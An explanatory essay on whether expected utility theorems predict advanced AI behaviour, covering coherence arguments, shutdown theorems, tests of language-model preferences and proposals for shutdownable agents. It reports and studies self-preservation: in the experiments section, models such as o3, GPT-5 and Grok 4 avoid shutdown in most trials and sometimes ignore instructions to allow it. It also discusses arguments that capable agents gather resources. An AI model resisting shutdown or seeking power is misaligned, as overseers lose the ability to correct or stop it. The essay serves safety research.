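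Nielsen and Rigotti also made the same people choose between the same gambles without letting them say "I don't know". In 14% of the cases where people had stated a preference, they now chose the other gamble. If we count these reversals as hidden gaps, 98% of people had incomplete preferences. This count is very generous, because someone who contradicted herself by accident in one of every 20 comparisons would have about a 90% chance of doing so at least once in 45. The reversals were most common for the pairs that other people said they couldn't compare, which supports reading them as gaps. But this pattern could also appear if people make more mistakes on harder questions, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't separate gaps from random variation in choice.

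Estimates of indecision from other experiments also depend on the method. In Nielsen and Rigotti's survey of earlier work, about 10% of people showed indecision in one pair of studies and 87% reported being unsure in another. In an experiment with headphones, 35% paid a small fee to postpone their choice.

Forcing people to choose may make them look less rational than they are. Violations of transitivity made up 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences when people could say they didn't know, or 3.3% if we also count violations involving ties. However, only 29% of the violations in forced choices involved a pair the person had called equal or incomparable, so most must have another cause or come from gaps in their preferences that people hadn't noticed.

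## Do the theorems show that advanced AI will maximize expected utility?

Some researchers use expected utility theory to predict how advanced artificial intelligence will behave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that self-improving machines would come to act as expected utility maximizers, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar case in later essays. This *coherence argument* has two premises and a conclusion:

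1. An agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximizer will make self-defeating choices, meaning that another available plan would have served its own preferences better.
2. Sufficiently capable agents don't make self-defeating choices.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable agents will act as expected utility maximizers.

Many authors add that such agents will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because an agent can usually achieve more of what it wants if it has more resources and is still running.

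The first premise has some intuitive appeal. Suppose a hospital wants to save as many lives as possible, but spends $500,000 to save one patient in one ward while refusing to spend $100,000 per patient in another. It could save five people instead of one by moving the money. To rule out all such improvements, it has to use the same price for a life everywhere, as if it were maximizing a single quantity.

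### What the cited theorems prove

Researchers have cited several theorems in support of the first premise. In 2023 Thornley objected that none of them establishes it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't imply that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose anything, and neither does Savage's.

*Dutch book* arguments do concern losses. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and another $60 for one worth $100 if it doesn't, so it is certain to lose $20. But this only shows that the agent's probabilities should add up to 1. The argument doesn't limit which outcomes the agent prefers or require the agent to be able to compare them all.

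The *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, comes closest. Suppose a delivery robot must pick a route before it knows the weather:

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Hill path | 4 | 0 |
| Main road | 0 | 4 |
| Tunnel | 1 | 1 |

The tunnel is a poor choice, because tossing a coin between the path and the road gives an average of 2 in either weather. The path or the road also averages at least 2 whatever the chance of rain, so the tunnel never has the highest expected utility. Wald showed that, under certain conditions, if no other policy beats a policy in this way, then that policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. But the numbers in the table are already utilities, so the theorem assumes an agent that can compare all the possible results. It therefore can't show that an agent with preferential gaps must fill them.

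Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the need to avoid exploitation. Thornley replies that he overlooked the completeness axiom, since an agent can avoid circular preferences without ranking every pair of options. Money-pump arguments are more relevant to the first premise, but they are not theorems, and an agent with incomplete preferences can usually avoid exploitation by following Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Gustafsson's arguments are also about what rationality requires, while the coherence argument is about how machines will behave.

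The philosopher Adam Bales analysed a version of the argument based on exploitation. He too concluded that it fails, although he thinks studying how it fails can help us decide how to model advanced AI. One difficulty is that an agent only has to avoid the losing trades that somebody actually offers it. A machine could have circular preferences about things it never trades and lose nothing as a result.

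### The search for a better theorem

Some people replied to Thornley that the result he said was missing follows easily from the complete class theorem. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a post responding to the dispute, turns the first premise into an exact conjecture about one-player games with any number of turns. One strategy *dominates* another if it never gives a worse outcome and sometimes gives a better one. The conjecture is that every undominated strategy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and utilities.

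The post disproves this with a simple game. Someone has secretly written down a whole number. You can refuse to play, or you can name a number. If you name the secret number, you lose something, and if you name any other number, you win something.

Refusing is undominated, because any number you name might be the secret one, but it can't maximize expected utility. Suppose losing is 999 times as bad as winning is good. Playing is then better than refusing if you name a number with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the secret one. Because the probabilities add up to 1, at most 1,000 numbers can have a chance of 1 in 1,000 or more, which leaves infinitely many you could name. The same reasoning works however bad the loss is.

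This counterexample needs infinitely many numbers. If there were only ten, refusing would maximize expected utility for someone who thought them equally likely and considered losing more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The post notes that the conjecture is true for one-turn games and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

A commenter objected that refusing every bet that could possibly lose passes up free money. The objection is sensible, but it assumes that the player assigns probabilities, which is part of what the theorem was supposed to prove. Another commenter expected that in richer environments nearly all undominated strategies would come close to maximizing utility, provided the agent's preferences were simple compared with its world. Nobody in the discussion managed to state this precisely enough to prove it.

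### Every behaviour maximizes something

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection, that we can predict almost nothing about an AI's behavior from the conclusion that it maximizes expected utility. A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every complete history of the world in which it twitches at every opportunity, and 0 to all the others. We can do the same for a robot that breaks down, or for one that switches itself off whenever anybody asks.

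The same problem arose with Machina's mother, where describing outcomes in enough detail could make any choice satisfy the axioms. Defenders usually answer that they have simpler utility functions in mind, which depend on results such as how much money or territory the agent ends up with. This restriction makes the conclusion informative, but it is an additional assumption about what AI systems will value, and none of the theorems supports it. The first premise is true of any behaviour, and therefore uninformative, if utilities can depend on whole histories, but it may be false if they can depend only on a few kinds of results.

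### From maximizing to resisting shutdown

An agent with simple goals may still have several of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying switched on can help an agent achieve one goal while interfering with another, such as respecting what people want. His main question is whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would set back many goals, so we need to know what the agent values, and how strongly, before we can predict what it will do.

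Thornley has also proved a theorem about shutdown. It concerns an agent that looks ahead, satisfies several conditions weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and cares about tampering with its shutdown button only for the effects. The agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody does, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when somebody does. Thornley also argues that an agent with enough preferences to be useful will often have one of these two preferences.

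Thorstad replies that an actual request to shut down can change the agent's preferences. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. A request can also be evidence that something is about to go wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences has a reason to comply. This answers the claim that Thornley's theorem alone shows that AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But it is reassuring only about agents that have learned to care about people's wishes or welfare, and we can't infer from the theorem how likely that is.

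Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to estimate how likely an agent is to avoid shutdown without knowing its goals. They assume that training determines how the agent values familiar situations but does not constrain its values in new ones. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or move among *n* other states that it can keep returning to. For any set of values that makes shutdown best, swapping the value of being shut down with the value of one of those other states means shutdown is no longer best, provided the agent is patient enough. There are *n* such swaps, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when there are nine other states.

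The proof treats all these goals as equally likely, and Thorstad finds this implausible. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes, and language models can also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. He is right that the 90% figure is not a forecast, but it does show that the result of training depends heavily on how well a system generalizes.

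Some experiments have directly tested whether AI models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. This looks more like confusion between two instructions than a settled aim to stay on. However, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that most models resisted more when the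 instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers use for instructions that should take priority.

### Pressure instead of proof

The best defence of the coherence argument is that incoherent agents face pressure to become more goal-directed, even if no theorem guarantees that they will. The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in 2021 that this pressure exists. An agent that wastes resources could get more of what it wants by changing, so it has a reason to correct itself. Its developers also have a reason to correct it, and customers may replace it with a less wasteful competitor. Training has a similar effect because it repeatedly adjusts a system to raise its score, and systems that undo their own work usually score badly.

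This argument doesn't depend on every undominated strategy maximizing expected utility, so Thornley's objection is weaker against it. The argument also fits how people build AI. But the pressure only acts on mistakes that lower the score, in situations that come up often enough to matter. It may be weak where consistency takes a lot of computation, or where nobody can say which of two results is better.

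The argument also doesn't establish what the system will be consistent about. Training can bring a chess program very close to maximizing its chance of winning, but the program doesn't protect its power supply, because it only chooses moves on a board. An AI system that runs a business for months will have many more options, and staying on may help it finish the job. Systems that pursue long tasks in the world therefore probably have a stronger incentive to resist shutdown, particularly if developers reward results without checking how the systems got them.

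### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Researchers have begun testing language models against the axioms. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

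Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models resist changes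 to their values.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more complete preferences, but their evidence is that these models choose more decisively and consistently. A model that can only answer "A" or "B" cannot indicate that it doesn't rank the two options, even as equal.

Later studies found that language models choose consistently in some respects but not in others. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten of Meta's Llama models. They found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in only 11 instances, all in versions adapted for conversation. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models were close to perfect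 on transitivity and continuity, and rejected investments that were worse in every respect. But changing an option's position in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning first satisfied the axioms more often and tended to choose the option with the higher average payment. They were still inconsistent in some ways. A small Qwen model strongly preferred known probabilities to unknown ones, as people do with Ellsberg's urn, and it never gambled when told to imagine mild fear.

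The least orderly results come from moral choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using twelve sets of cases for each model. They applied three tests:

| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| Most choices between each pair fit one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| At least 90% of choices between each pair fit one ranking | 8 of 60 |
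| Choices fit a random mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models passed the first and third tests and had very similar rankings. Averages can hide a lot of inconsistency. If a model always picks an option when it comes first but only 20% of the time when it comes second, the average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference.

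Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so their results are better evidence for a consistent average ranking than for consistent individual choices. But they report that larger models answer more consistently when the wording changes. Wasson and colleagues recorded each model's first word without letting it reason, which may have made the models look less orderly than they are in use.

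In 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied whether AI systems make systematic mistakes, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or erratic ones. They measured the share of a model's error that varied randomly from one attempt to the next. This share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were less erratic in some experiments and more erratic in others. These results cast doubt on the idea that more capable models are always more coherent, but erratic failures can also be dangerous.

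### Do these preferences guide behaviour?

An expected utility maximizer should work harder when success would bring something it values. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do this. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas, including government policies and countries whose people might be saved from illness. On average, these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

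They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was a competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking with entries written for one in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the quality of each pair without seeing the promised outcomes. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt:

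| Entry being tested | Compared with | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct request for effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' essays, even though the models could clearly write better when asked to. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than they did in a competition with nothing at stake.

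One explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. However, they did worse work when the outcome was harmful, so they didn't ignore the consequences described in the prompt. Training to refuse harmful requests may explain that effect without any general tendency to pursue preferred outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models available, and effort on a writing task is only one way preferences could matter. Their results are still a good reason not to treat a fitted utility function as evidence of a motive. Mazeika and colleagues' question about the paintings asked models to name a choice, which is much closer to the original survey than doing a better job to bring that choice about.

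### Training agents to have gaps

If capable agents don't need complete preferences, designers may be able to make AI safer by leaving some preferences out. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. An agent that collects coins would prefer three coins to two in a ten-step run, but would have no preference between any ten-step run and any twenty-step run.

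Indifference between an early shutdown and a longer run would not be enough, because adding one coin to the longer run would give the agent a reason to prevent the shutdown.

Now suppose the agent could spend a coin to block the shutdown button. It compares blocking with not blocking separately for each possible run length. Blocking leaves it with one coin fewer whether the run is short or long, so it doesn't block the button.

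To train such agents, the researchers let them play the same game many times and reduce the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. An agent then does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can within each run. The researchers measure two things. *Neutrality* is

−Σ *P*(*l*) log₂ *P*(*l*),

where *P*(*l*) is the probability that the run has length *l*. It is highest when every length is equally likely. *Usefulness* is

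Σ *P*(*l*) × (expected coins in a run of length *l*) / (most coins possible in that length).

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this training from simple agents to neural networks that move around a grid and to language models. Its online summary reports that the grid agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally rewarded agents, depending on the training method. The researchers also tested whether the language models would pay to influence when shutdown happened. After training, the average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. Paying was the most likely choice in more than half of the prompts before training and in 1% or fewer afterwards. These results are encouraging because the training didn't cover this situation, but a fully neutral agent would never pay, and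 these models still did so fairly often.

Thorstad's main criticism is that usefulness is the wrong measure. Suppose a short run contains one coin, and pressing a button extends the run so that the agent can collect two. A conventional agent presses the button and gets two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins, yet its usefulness is a perfect ½ × 1/1 + ½ × 2/2 = 1. If the longer run contained 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and still score 1. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he is better off not paying his taxes. The man ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores its own influence on how long it runs.

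A defender of the proposal would reply that the agent is meant to ignore this influence, because an agent that tries to extend its run whenever it would benefit will also resist shutdown whenever it would benefit. But the lower output matters for Grace's argument about pressure, because a company that compares AI systems by total output would choose the one that collects 100 coins. Neutral agents may therefore need protection from commercial competition as well as from money pumps.

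Benavoli and colleagues propose a second departure from the axioms. They argue that the instruction to shut down should take absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for disobeying it. This violates continuity, since the agent would not accept even a tiny chance of disobedience, however large the benefit. The main difficulty is that real systems can rarely make the chance of disobedience exactly zero, so an agent that always put reducing it first might never do its work.

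They also recommend letting people report gaps in their preferences when their judgements are used to train AI. Developers often ask a person which of two answers is better without letting her say that she can't compare them. If she picks one today and the other tomorrow, the system may treat the change as a mistake and her as unreliable, which would give it less reason to let her switch it off.
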